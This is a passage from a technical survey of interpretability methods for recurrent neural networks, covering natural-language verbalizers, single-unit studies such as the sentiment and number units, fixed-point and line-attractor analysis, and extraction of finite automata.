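Here ε is random noise and a² + b² = 1. If h is (1, 0) and the noise has moved x to a point halfway between "right" and "up", the word "horizontal" settles the matter. The reconstructor uses x and the text to estimate the noise, and the verbalizer's reward is

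R = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ

where E denotes an average, ε̂ is the estimate, and λ = log(a²/b²) runs from mostly noise to mostly signal. In the four-vector example, this reward favours "horizontal" over an uninformative text by about log 2, the value of halving the possibilities.

The table compares Flow-NLA with the ordinary NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained. "Unsupported" includes contradicted claims. "Accuracy" measures how well a language model could infer properties of the source, such as its topic, from the NLA's text.

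| target model | unsupported claims: ordinary → Flow | writing defects per text: ordinary → Flow | accuracy: ordinary → Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% → 71.9% | 1.63 → 0.99 | 79.7% → 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% → 60.8% | 1.38 → 0.89 | 84.2% → 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% → 72.8% | 1.50 → 0.75 | 77.5% → 78.4% |

The share of unsupported claims falls by 9 to 17 percentage points with little change in accuracy, but most claims remain unsupported. Flow-NLA mainly prevents the increase that ordinary training causes after the warm start, and its reward still doesn't check any claim against the source.

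### Training the model to be readable

Dingeto changes the target model instead. The method, RECAP, adds small linear classifiers to a hidden layer during training. They must predict chosen facts about the text, such as which words have recently occurred, and the model minimises

loss = L_text + w · L_facts

where L_text is the usual loss for predicting the next token, L_facts is the classifiers' error, and w sets its weight. In the exclusive-or task, a classifier for "only the first input is on" would count against the counting network, which has no trace of this fact, and in favour of the difference network, which does.

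In artificial stories built from templates, new verbalizers for models trained with RECAP stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time. On Pythia-160M, a small real language model, 44 to 46% of the words the verbalizer named were correct, compared with 6% without RECAP. With 64 chosen words, the loss on ordinary text rose by 0.010 nats, which isn't distinguishable from zero. A rise of that size lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 1%.

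Probes improved more than the texts did. A new probe ranked the verbalizer's true claims above its false ones with an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 for the ordinary model's probe. Dingeto then replaced true words in the texts with false ones chosen to keep the reconstruction score high. The new probe still detected the false words with an AUROC of 0.952, while the ordinary model's probe fell to 0.508, about chance.

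For these facts, one could read the probe instead of the text. RECAP gave no advantage for words outside the chosen list, so it can't be used to verify the unexpected findings that make free-form descriptions attractive. It also has to be part of the target model's training, and its effect fades within a few hundred steps if training continues without the classifiers. It doesn't show that the model uses the facts it stores, and when Dingeto patched the activations at that layer, the model's behaviour barely changed.

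## What does a recurrent network store in its hidden units?

The hidden activations of a recurrent network depend on earlier inputs as well as the current one, so the same input can produce different activations at different times. A unit may also hold information that affects the output only many steps later.

The counting network for running parity shows both effects if we use it to track quotations. Many texts use the same mark to open and close a quotation. If the network receives 1 for each quotation mark and 0 for any other character, it outputs 1 inside a quotation and 0 outside.

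| character | input | h₁ | h₂ | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| : | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| " | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| n | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| o | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| " | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| . | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The opening quotation mark gives the hidden activations (1, 0) and the closing mark gives (2, 1), although both are the same input character. The letters inside the quotation also give (1, 0), so the activations don't identify the current character. A list of the characters that excite h₂ most would contain only quotation marks, and a reader would need the preceding text to see that they are all closing marks.

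The effect of an ablation also depends on timing. Setting h₂ to zero throughout changes nothing until the closing mark, where the output becomes 2 instead of 0, so h₂ would seem useless in a test that stopped 200 characters into a 300-character quotation. Setting h₁ to zero only at the letter "n" causes errors that continue after that step. The output falls to 0, the network then treats the closing mark as an opening one, and it outputs 1 for the ordinary text that follows.

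### Elman's word predictors

*Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (Elman, 1991) summarises Elman's first experiment on this problem, from 1990, in which he trained a simple recurrent network to predict the next word in sentences of two or three words. Each word had its own input unit, so the encoding of a word gave no information about its grammar or meaning. After training, the hidden states fell into groups for nouns and verbs. The nouns divided further into animate and inanimate, and the animate nouns into humans and animals. These distinctions help with prediction because different kinds of word can follow each group.

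Clustering shows which states are similar, but not how the network moves from one state to the next. For his 1991 study, Elman therefore followed the hidden state through whole sentences. His network had 70 hidden units in its main layer and a vocabulary of about two dozen words, and the sentences came from an artificial grammar that allowed nested relative clauses. The network couldn't learn to predict the next word when complex sentences were common from the start. It succeeded when training began with only simple sentences and the share of complex ones rose in steps to 75%. On new sentences, the cosine between its predictions and the true probabilities of the next word averaged 0.852.

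In one test, Elman compared the network's hidden states on "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy". The main verb has to agree with the first word, and the three words in between are the same in both sentences. Along the second principal component, the hidden states separated at the first word, stayed apart through "who boys chase", and came together again after the main verb, when the subject's number no longer mattered.

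The first and eleventh components showed the level of embedding. In a plot of these two, a relative clause traced roughly the same path as a main clause but in another part of the plane, and the path of a clause inside that clause was shifted further. The pattern became unreliable after about three levels. A plot of only the first two components would have missed it, because ten components had more variance than the eleventh.

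Elman found these components by looking through the trajectories, and with 70 to choose from, some will seem meaningful by chance. The second component separated singular from plural subjects in simple sentences too, so chance is a less likely explanation for that one. But the trajectories, like the output of a probe, still show only correlations.

Elman also noticed that the network kept unnecessary information. In "boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy", the correct predictions are the same in both relative clauses, yet the network's hidden states differed between them. The parity network also keeps an unnecessary distinction between its states (2, 1) and (0, 0), which lead to the same later outputs. Elman concluded that such a network has no fixed representation of a word, only the state the word produces after a particular history.

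### Cells for quotations and line lengths

Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, looked for single units with a clear role in networks trained on real text. They trained LSTMs with up to three layers to predict the next character in *War and Peace* or in the Linux source code. To inspect a memory cell, they coloured each character of a text by the cell's value, tanh(c).

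One cell's activation was high at the start of each line and fell with every character until the line ended. *War and Peace* had a line break about every 70 characters, so tracking the position in the line helps to predict the next break. Other cells switched on inside quotations or comments, or became more active as code was indented more deeply. The quotation cell stayed on through a passage of about 230 characters, even though training passed error signals back over only 100. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the cell first developed on short quotations and then generalised to longer ones.

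They also measured how often each forget gate was above 0.9, and described cells whose gate was almost always above that value as nearly perfect integrators. But a cut-off of 0.9 is too low to show that a cell retains information for long. A gate fixed at 0.9 leaves about 35% of a value after ten steps and practically nothing after 230. To keep half of the value for 230 steps, the gate would have to average about 0.997, unless the cell receives the same information again in the meantime.

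The network's predictions are better evidence of long-range memory. Karpathy and colleagues compared the LSTM with a model that used only the last 20 characters. For closing braces in the Linux code, the LSTM's advantage was small when the opening brace was within 20 characters. The advantage grew as the distance increased to about 60 characters, then slowly shrank. This shows that the LSTM used text from more than 20 characters back, but not that it relied on any of the pictured cells.

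The pictures are selected examples, and the paper gives no count of readable cells. Later researchers found few such cells in networks trained on text. *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) reports that single units rarely had a clear meaning, except for some that tracked quotations, brackets and commas. Units with a clear meaning were more common in a network trained on chord sequences from rock and pop songs, where a single unit could switch on at the start of a standard progression and off at its end. *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ming, Cao and colleagues, 2017) reports that a word generally changed almost every hidden unit, and that each unit could respond strongly to many words.

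### The sentiment unit

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) give a more abstract example in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network processed the text one byte (roughly one character) at a time and learned to predict the next byte, without any labels showing which reviews were positive.

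The researchers then trained linear probes on the final cell values to classify reviews. They penalised the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes most weights to zero. This penalty worked especially well when there were few labelled examples, as one would expect if only a few units mattered. Inspecting the weights, they found one unit that closely tracked sentiment. A single threshold on this unit classified IMDB film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a probe on all 4,096 units.

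Radford and colleagues took the small difference as a sign that the unit holds almost everything the network retains about sentiment. But the other 4,095 units could hold much of the same information, and adding them to the probe would then also improve it very little. Telling these possibilities apart would require training a probe without the sentiment unit.

They also had the network write reviews with the unit fixed at 1 or −1, the limits of its range. The reviews became mostly positive or negative to match, so the unit does influence the output, though some reviews written with the negative setting contained positive sentences. Fixing the unit at an extreme for an entire review may also create hidden states that don't occur in normal use.

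### Two units for singular and plural

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, traced how several connected units carry out one grammatical task, choosing the right verb form after a phrase such as "the boy near the cars". They studied an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, which other researchers had trained on Wikipedia. The network was correct if it gave "greets" a higher probability than "greet", so guessing would score 50%.

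When each of the 1,300 units was set to zero in turn, only two had a large and consistent effect in sentences where the noun before the verb differed in number from the subject. Each condition in the table has 600 sentences.

| example | intact network | singular unit removed | plural unit removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | 54.2% | loss below 10% |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0% | loss below 10% | 48.0% |

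Both units were in the second layer. Their gates explain how they can hold the subject's number past another noun. An idealised version of the singular unit would work as follows, with f, i and o for the forget, input and output gates and g for the candidate value:

| word just read | f | i | g | cell value c | o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy | 0 | 1 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| near | 1 | 0 | any | −0.9 | 0 |
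| the | 1 | 0 | any | −0.9 | 0 |
| cars | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 1 |

At "boy", the cell drops its old value and stores −0.9. The input gate then closes, so the candidate value at "cars" has no effect. The output gate opens at "cars" because the network is about to predict the verb, and the unit's activation becomes tanh(−0.9) ≈ −0.72. This negative activation raises the score of "greets" through negative weights to singular verbs and lowers the score of "greet" through positive weights to plural verbs. The real gates followed this pattern closely, except that the input gate stayed slightly open for one step after the subject. The plural unit worked the same way, but stored plural subjects.

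The gates must stay in these positions until the verb arrives. Lakretz and colleagues first looked for units whose activations predicted how deeply a word was nested in the sentence's grammatical structure. One of these, unit 1150, was active from the subject to the main verb, and then its activation fell abruptly. It had unusually positive weights to the forget gates of both number units and unusually negative weights to their input gates, so while active it pushes both units to keep their values and block new ones. It behaved the same way when a relative clause separated the subject from the verb, but the ablation tests in the table cover only phrases such as "near the cars".

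Removing either of the two number units did little harm in "the boy greets", because other units also held the number of the noun. A linear probe was trained on the activations of all units except these two at the subject, then applied to the later words. After a second noun of the other number, its AUROC fell to about zero, meaning its predictions were almost exactly reversed, because the other units had switched to the number of the latest noun. Removing ten of these short-range units reduced accuracy on the easier sentences more than removing random sets of ten.

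When the network chose the wrong verb, the long-range units were still almost always right. Lakretz and colleagues suspect that the short-range units sometimes outweigh them. So even a correct account of the singular and plural units doesn't predict every answer.

The choice of test sentences also affected the result. On a set of natural sentences, removing the plural unit lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing the singular unit changed it by less than ten points. Someone who used only these sentences could have missed the singular unit.

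### Tools for following units through a text

LSTMVis is an interactive program for finding units that are active together over part of a text. A user selects a phrase, such as "a little prince", and a threshold ℓ. The program lists the units whose values stay at or above ℓ throughout the phrase, then searches a large text for other passages where many of the same units are on. It shows the 50 best matches, with labels such as parts of speech if the user supplies them.

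In a language model trained on newspaper text, selecting a noun phrase returned almost only noun phrases, and selecting the start of a verb phrase returned mainly verb phrases. Strobelt and colleagues point out that the program can't confirm or refute an idea suggested by such matches, so they separately analysed all the labelled phrases of more than one word. The patterns of units that were on largely separated noun phrases from verb phrases.

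The user's choice of threshold can change what a unit seems to do. In the parity network, a threshold of 0.5 makes h₁ "on" from the opening mark to the closing mark. With a threshold of 1.5, it is on only at the closing mark, like h₂. The singular unit in Lakretz and colleagues' network stores its information as a negative number, so a search for high values would also miss it.

RNNVis, the program by Ming and colleagues, summarises how each unit responds to each word. Because the response depends on the earlier text, it takes an average:

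s(w) = average of (cₜ − cₜ₋₁) over all occurrences of the word w

The program then groups the units and the words, matching each group of units with a group of words they respond to strongly. In one LSTM with 600 units per layer, "he" and "she" produced similar responses, while "for" produced a very different pattern.

A unit's average response to an input can hide how that response depends on earlier inputs, which is what makes recurrent units hard to interpret. Suppose a cell has the value 1 inside quotations and 0 outside. It changes by +1 at each opening mark and by −1 at each closing mark, so its average response to the mark is 0. Quotation marks would seem irrelevant to this cell, although they are the only characters that change it. RNNVis can also plot how widely a unit's responses vary, which would reveal the problem, but the user has to think to check.

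### Information that moves between units

Both programs make it easy to follow one unit over time, which is most useful if the unit keeps the same role. In *Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations*, Hintze, Najam and Schossau (2025) tested whether units do so in small networks with 12 recurrent units. In one task, a network received three bits at different times and had to report them after a delay. For each delay setting, they trained 20 simple recurrent networks, 20 gated recurrent unit (GRU) networks and 20 LSTMs.

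For every time step after a bit arrived, they looked for the units that carried it to the output. Their measure is

I = H(X_in; X_out; Y_R | Y₀)

which is the information that the input, the output and a set of units Y_R share, and that the remaining units Y₀ don't contain. Starting with all 12 units in Y_R, the method repeatedly removes the one whose removal costs the least information. To check the ranking, the researchers set units to zero. Removing the units that ranked highest for one bit damaged the report of that bit more than the reports of the others.

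In the gated networks and LSTMs, a bit settled in certain units after about three steps and stayed there. In simple recurrent networks trained with a fixed delay, it moved from unit to unit, so a unit that held the first bit at step 8 might not hold it at step 9. When the delay varied during training, the simple networks also tended to keep each bit in the same units.

Hintze and colleagues describe the movement as random diffusion. It could instead be orderly, like the delay lines that Rumelhart and colleagues described. Fixed delay lines don't work when the answer is due at varying times, which would explain why the movement mostly disappeared when the timing varied. In all three types of network, most bits were spread over several units, and a unit could carry more than one bit.

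### What carries over to newer recurrent models

In a basic state-space model, the hidden state is a weighted sum of past inputs. If the matrix A in its update is diagonal, one entry of the state is

hₜ = b(xₜ + a·xₜ₋₁ + a²·xₜ₋₂ + …)

where a and b are fixed numbers and x is the layer's input. One can therefore calculate exactly what each earlier input contributes. The parity network has no such breakdown, because the effect of a quotation mark depends on how many came before it. In a deep model, however, xₜ comes from earlier layers and may already depend on earlier tokens in a complicated way.

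The value of a sets how long the entry keeps information. With a = 0.99, 37% of a contribution is left after 100 steps, while with a = 0.5, only 0.1% is left after ten. Because the rate of decay doesn't depend on the text, the entry can't work like the number units, which hold a subject's number until the verb arrives and then drop it.

Mamba and similar designs let a and b vary with the layer's input, which gives them roughly the roles of a forget gate and an input gate, so a unit like the singular one is possible in principle. But LSTM gates also take in the previous hidden state, which is how unit 1150 can control number units in its own layer. Mamba's gates depend only on the layer's input, so information about sentence structure would have to reach them from an earlier layer. These conclusions follow from the equations alone, and experiments are needed to find out whether a trained model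 contains such units.

A looped transformer is recurrent in a different sense. It applies the same layers several times to the same text, so a hidden unit has a separate activation for each token on each pass. Hintze and colleagues saw information move in simple networks that also reuse the same weights, so a description of a unit that is correct on the first pass would need to be checked separately on later ones.

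## How does a recurrent network compute over time?

A recurrent network's hidden state can be treated as a point in space that moves at each time step. Researchers can then use dynamical systems theory to look for places where the point stops, and places it approaches or moves away from. This describes the hidden state as a whole, without first interpreting each unit.

### A unit that stores one bit

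Consider a recurrent network with a single tanh unit, which feeds its own activation back with a weight of 2:

hₜ = tanh(2hₜ₋₁ + xₜ)

A fixed point is a state that the network maps to itself while the input stays constant. With an input of zero, the equation h = tanh(2h) has three solutions, 0 and about ±0.957. The slope of the update at a fixed point, here 2(1 − h²), determines how a small displacement from that point changes at each step. At 0 the slope is 2, so the displacement doubles and the state moves away, which makes this fixed point unstable. At ±0.957 the slope is about 0.17, so the displacement shrinks to about a sixth of its size at each step, and these fixed points are stable. Stable fixed points are also called attractors.

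With two attractors, the unit can store one bit. Suppose it starts at −0.957 and receives a single pulse at step 1, followed by zeros:

| step | state after a pulse of 1 | state after a pulse of 2 | state after a pulse of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.72 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| 2 | −0.90 | 0.17 | 0.92 |
| 3 | −0.95 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| 4 | −0.96 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| 5 | −0.96 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| 6 | −0.96 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

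A pulse of 3 flips the bit from negative to positive, and the unit stays positive after the pulse ends. A pulse of 1 has no lasting effect. The unstable fixed point at 0 is the boundary, and a pulse has to exceed about 1.915 to carry the state across it. A pulse of 2 carries the state just past 0, where it moves slowly at first.

### Finding fixed points in a large network

For a network with hundreds of units, researchers have to search for fixed points numerically. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, introduced a method for this. They wrote it for networks that change continuously in time, but it works the same way for networks that move in steps. If F is the network's update, the procedure is:

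1. Run the trained network on its task and save many of the hidden states it passes through.
2. Choose an input to hold constant, often zero.
3. Starting from each saved state, use gradient descent to minimise q(h) = ½‖F(h) − h‖², which is half the squared distance the state would move in one step. The weights stay fixed and only h changes.
4. Keep the distinct end points. If q is zero, apart from rounding errors, the state is a fixed point. If q is small but not zero, it is a slow point.

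Running the network would find only the attractors. When the one-bit unit runs from h = 0.3, it moves to 0.957. Gradient descent on q from the same start ends at 0, as it does from any start between −0.44 and 0.44. The point at 0 is unstable, and it determines whether a pulse flips the bit.

Slow points matter because a network may need to remember something only for a short time. If the one-bit unit receives a constant input of 0.6, it no longer has a negative fixed point. But a state that starts at −0.957 still takes 12 steps to become positive, and for several of those steps it is near −0.7 and moves by only about 0.035 per step. That is slow enough to keep the bit in a task that lasts five steps. Sussillo and Barak call this kind of slow point the ghost of a fixed point.

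### What the eigenvalues mean

Close to a fixed point h*, a network behaves almost like a linear one:

hₜ − h* ≈ J(hₜ₋₁ − h*)

Each entry Jᵢⱼ of the Jacobian matrix J is the derivative of unit i's next activation with respect to unit j's current activation. An eigenvector of J is a direction in which the network only rescales a displacement. The eigenvalue λ is the scaling factor, so after t steps the displacement is λᵗ times its original size.

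| eigenvalue | effect on a displacement in that direction |
|---|---|
| size well below 1 | the network forgets it within a few steps |
| close to 1 | the network holds it |
| size above 1 | it grows, so the state leaves the fixed point |
| complex pair | the state rotates, so activations oscillate |

The time constant τ = 1/|ln|λ|| is the number of steps in which a displacement shrinks to 37% of its size or, in an unstable direction, grows to about 2.7 times its size. It is 0.6 steps for an eigenvalue of 0.17 and about 1,000 steps for 0.999. The eigenvalue pair 0.99(cos 36° ± i sin 36°) gives an oscillation that repeats every ten steps while its amplitude shrinks by 1% per step.

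Sussillo and Barak first applied the method to a network of 1,000 units that stored three bits. Each of its three inputs occasionally sent a pulse of 1 or −1, and the matching output had to hold the sign of the latest pulse. Searches from 600 states found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of the three bits. Another 16 were saddles with one unstable direction. These attract the network's state along every other direction, then push it away one of two ways along the unstable one. The last two had four unstable directions and no obvious function.

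To check that the network used a saddle to switch between memories, the researchers increased the size of one pulse from 0 to 1 in small steps. As the pulse grew, the state passed closer and closer to the saddle and then crossed to the other attractor, much as the one-bit unit does around 0.

A second network, with 200 units, produced sine waves at 51 frequencies, and a constant input selected the frequency. Its fixed points depended on that input, so the researchers included the input when searching for them. For every frequency, the network's state followed a loop around a fixed point with two unstable directions. The eigenvalues at that point gave a rotation speed that closely matched the target frequency, even though the state stayed far from the point.

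A third network, with 100 units, had to output the average of the last two pulses, which could be any size, so it had to store two continuous numbers. The search found a two-dimensional sheet of slow points but only two true fixed points. The state drifted along the sheet so slowly that the researchers simulated 1,000 seconds to follow the drift, while a normal trial lasted about 30 seconds.

### Lines that accumulate evidence

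A network that keeps a running total needs a continuous range of stable states. If these form a line, it is a line attractor. The update hₜ = hₜ₋₁ + xₜ is the simplest case, because every value of h is a fixed point when the input is zero. A version with two units shows how a network can receive information in one unit and store it in another:

h₁,ₜ = h₁,ₜ₋₁ + 0.5h₂,ₜ₋₁

h₂,ₜ = 0.5h₂,ₜ₋₁ + xₜ

Suppose the input is 1 for the word "great", −1 for "bad" and 0 for neutral words. After "great", the state is (0, 1). Neutral words then move it to (0.5, 0.5), (0.75, 0.25) and so on toward (1, 0). Someone looking for the unit that responds to "great" would pick h₂, but ten neutral words later almost all the information is in h₁.

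The eigenvalues are 1 and 0.5. The eigenvector for 1 is (1, 0), the direction in which the network stores information. The corresponding left eigenvector, (1, 1), determines how much of a displacement the network stores, so a displacement of (a, b) eventually becomes (a + b, 0). A displacement of (1, −1) therefore decays to zero, although it changes both units at first.

*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) describes this kind of mechanism in networks trained to classify reviews as positive or negative. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, two or three principal components explained about 90% of the variance in the hidden states. The researchers found about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay along a curve aligned with the output weights. Positive words pushed the state towards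 one end, negative words pushed it towards the other, and neutral words had little effect. This line runs across many units, unlike Radford and colleagues' single sentiment unit.

The eigenvalues show how long the effect of a word lasts. The slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens, and the next two had time constants of about 100. Since the average Yelp review has about 175 words, only a few directions can carry information from the start of a review to the end.

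This account implies that the network mostly adds up positive and negative words, ignoring their order. A simple model that does just that correctly classified 93.4% of Yelp reviews, compared with 95.1% for the LSTM. On IMDB film reviews, the simple model did better, with 88.5% against 86.9%. The LSTM's small advantage on Yelp may come from handling phrases such as "not bad" better, but Maheswaranathan and colleagues did not find a mechanism for this.

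They also replaced the LSTM's update with its linear approximation at the nearest fixed point. The error was about 10% for a single step, but errors accumulated over a review, and the linear version classified reviews much less accurately. However, a linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so a linear rule is nearly enough for the task.

The same network can also have several line attractors and use a different one for each question. In *Emergent representations of graphical structure in mechanistic neural models of causal judgment*, Triplett and Kay (2026) trained networks to judge cause and effect. Each network received a series of observations showing which variables (such as A, B and C) were active, and a question such as "does A cause B?" With three variables, the networks' mean accuracy on new observations was 95%. They did worst on chains, where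 A causes B and B causes C, and often answered that A caused C directly.

When a question was on and there were no observations, the fixed points formed a line from "false" to "true", with a separate line for each question. The largest eigenvalues were close to 1. When the question was whether A causes B, an observation of A alone pushed the state towards "false", and an observation of A and B together usually pushed it towards "true". But if the state was near the "false" end, observing both pushed it further towards "false".

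Changing the question also changes what an observation means. Seeing A and C without B is evidence against "A causes B" but in favour of "A causes C". Triplett and Kay attribute the difference to the left eigenvector, which changes with the question while the weights stay the same. In the two-unit example, changing the left eigenvector from (1, 1) to (1, −1) would similarly make the same push on h₂ move the total the other way.

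### Motifs shared between tasks

*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) studied networks that each learned 15 tasks. In one task, the network received a direction and had to remember it during a pause, then respond in the same direction. In a related task, it had to respond in the opposite direction. A separate input specified the task.

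Because the inputs were constant within each part of a trial, the researchers could find the fixed points for each part. During the pause, the fixed points formed a ring, with a position for every direction the network might have to store. At first this ring lay in dimensions that the output weights did not use, so the network could store a direction without responding. When the signal to respond arrived, the ring rotated into dimensions that affected the output.

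To test whether two tasks used the same ring, Driscoll and colleagues changed the input gradually from one to the other:

u = (1 − α)u₁ + αu₂

They raised α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and located the fixed points at each step. In a network trained on just the two memory tasks, the ring moved smoothly from one task to the other, which suggests that it was the same structure in both. The network handled the stimulus differently in each task. An unstable fixed point shifted with the task input, which sent the state to different places before it reached the ring.

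Driscoll and colleagues call such reusable pieces dynamical motifs. For tasks that required sorting directions into two categories, the network used a shared pair of attractors instead of a ring, because it only had to remember the category. For some other pairs of tasks, the relevant fixed point jumped at some value of α, so Driscoll and colleagues found no shared motif, though they note that a different path between the two inputs might still reveal one. Networks nearly ten times as large, trained without noise, also shared motifs, so limited network size doesn't explain the sharing.

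The researchers also grouped units by the parts of the tasks in which their activations varied most, and set the activations of whole groups to zero. Removing one group impaired only tasks with a delayed response. It disrupted the fixed points during the response but not while the stimulus was on. Separate groups appeared in networks with non-negative activations. Networks with tanh units had a similar organisation, but it did not line up with individual units, so grouping the units would not have revealed it.

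### A mechanism that appears only under noise

Fixed points are most useful when the network spends its time near them, or when the linear description stays accurate further away. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) studied networks that met neither condition.

A hidden Markov model switches at random between a few hidden states, and each state has its own probabilities for the visible outputs. Researchers trained simple recurrent networks with ReLU units to produce sequences with the same statistics as those from hidden Markov models. The networks' only input was random noise, which they needed to switch unpredictably. In the simplest example, one state of the Markov model produces output 1 with probability 99%, the other produces output 3 with probability 99%, and the model has a 5% chance of switching at each step.

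With the noise turned off, the trained networks always settled at a single fixed point. So noise was not occasionally moving the state between two attractors like those of the one-bit unit. This is partly because the published update has no biases, so doubling a state doubles the next state when there is no input. If a nonzero state were a fixed point, every positive multiple of it would be one too, and the network could not have two isolated attractors like those at ±0.957.

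With noise as input, the state of the two-state network moved around a closed loop. It passed slowly through two regions, one for each common output, and quickly between them. The fixed point gave little information about this loop because the network receives noise at every step of its task and its input is never zero.

Torre and colleagues therefore ran the network many times from each part of the loop and counted the steps until its most likely output changed. The change took more than 8 steps in the slow regions, 2 to 8 in "kick zones" next to them, and fewer than 2 in the transitions. They also repeated runs from the same starting state with different noise. Runs from a slow region spread out, and only some crossed to the other side, while runs from a transition followed nearly the same path whatever the noise.

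Six of the 150 units started the transitions. These "kick neurons" formed two groups of three, one for each direction of travel. Their values before the ReLU were strongly negative in the slow regions and close to zero in the kick zones, where a little noise could switch them on. Two larger groups, containing about 70 units, accumulated the noise and drove the kick neurons.

Interventions supported this account. When the researchers silenced the kick neurons, or removed the noise from the units that drove them, the state stayed trapped in its current region. When they doubled the kick neurons' activity, the state moved past the opposite region. The network kept switching when they changed the noise fed to units outside the accumulating groups. In this case, a few individual units explained more than the fixed point did, but the researchers needed a map of the state's movement to understand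 when those units mattered.

### Do networks trained on the same task compute in the same way?

Networks with different units can have the same dynamics. For example, the counting and difference networks for running parity both keep any previous output y between 0 and 1 when the input is 0, and replace it with 1 − y when the input is 1. With zero input, each therefore has a line of fixed points, (y, 0) in the counting network and (0, y) in the difference network. Neither network corrects errors, so an output of 0.9 stays at 0.9 until an input of 1 changes it to 0.1. A parity network with two attractors would correct such errors, so the task alone doesn't determine the dynamics.

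Several studies found similar dynamics in separately trained networks. Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared four types of network on three sets of reviews and found line attractors in nearly all of them, though a simple recurrent network trained on Yelp reviews also had an unstable oscillation. Torre and colleagues cite another study from 2019 in which the arrangement of fixed points did not depend on the type of network. Triplett and Kay found line attractors in networks trained with two, three or four variables. In Driscoll and colleagues' networks, tasks often shared fixed points, but the exact configuration of those points varied.

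Other studies emphasise how networks trained on the same task differ. Huang and colleagues (2025) compared 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks from neuroscience and found striking differences between equally successful networks, which they call solution degeneracy. A careful analysis of one network may therefore not apply to another. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, studied networks that classify what a user wants, such as adding a song to a playlist. The number and type of fixed points depended on the network's settings and on whether it was an LSTM or a GRU. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) also found several internal structures for one task, though a relatively independent group of units for the slow theta rhythm was largely the same from run to run. The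 paper recommends repeated training runs to separate such features from accidents of a single run.

Some of the disagreement arises because researchers compare different properties of networks. Two networks can both have a line attractor but differ in its shape, in how quickly the state returns to it, or in how they respond to unfamiliar inputs. Researchers who check only for a line attractor will classify these networks as the same.

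Separately trained networks can also agree because of how they were trained. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (2026) analyses a simple memory task with several possible solutions. Favouring small weights leads to a minimal solution in which the input, the recurrent weights and the output all use one direction. Standard training also tends to find this solution. If networks agree because their training favours the simplest solution, their agreement is weak evidence that a brain, or a network trained to resist noise, does the task in the same way.

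Comparing dynamics can still reveal differences that a probe misses. In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) trained networks to predict rewards when the true state of the task was partly hidden, then tested whether the hidden units represented "beliefs", the best possible estimates of the probability of each hidden state. In the task where rewards sometimes failed to arrive, a linear probe explained 67% of the variance in beliefs from the trained networks' activations, and 41% from the same networks before training. Some untrained networks could even support accurate reward predictions, but only the trained networks had dynamics resembling those of the beliefs.

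## Can a recurrent network be rewritten as explicit rules?

Fixed points and eigenvalues describe how a hidden state moves, but someone who has to approve a network may want rules they can read and check. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) mentions credit scoring and medical diagnosis as fields where a model may need such a check before anyone uses it.

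These rules usually take the form of a finite automaton. It has a fixed list of states, including a starting state, and a table that gives the next state for each pair of state and input symbol. Some states are accepting, and the automaton accepts a string if it is in one of them after reading the whole string. Otherwise it rejects the string. The set of strings it accepts is its language, and a language is regular if some finite automaton recognises it.

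### From hidden states to a table

Researchers were already extracting automata in the early 1990s. Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained recurrent networks on strings that did or didn't fit a small regular grammar. *Understanding AI from the Inside* compares this early work to the present search for circuits in language models. The basic procedure has four steps:

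1. Run the trained network on many strings and record its hidden states.
2. Divide the hidden states into groups.
3. For each group and each input symbol, note which group the next hidden state falls into.
4. Merge groups that give the same outputs for all possible later inputs.

The counting network for running parity has only three hidden states, so each can be its own group:

| group | hidden state (h₁, h₂) | output | next group if the input is 0 | next group if the input is 1 |
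|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | 0 | A | B |
| B | (1, 0) | 1 | B | C |
| C | (2, 1) | 0 | A | B |

Groups A and C have the same output, and any given input leads from both to the same next group. Their outputs will therefore match for all later inputs, so they merge. This leaves two states, "even" and "odd". An input of 1 switches between them, and an input of 0 leaves the state unchanged.

The difference network also has three hidden states, which merge into the same two. The automaton therefore describes what both networks compute, but not how their units do it.

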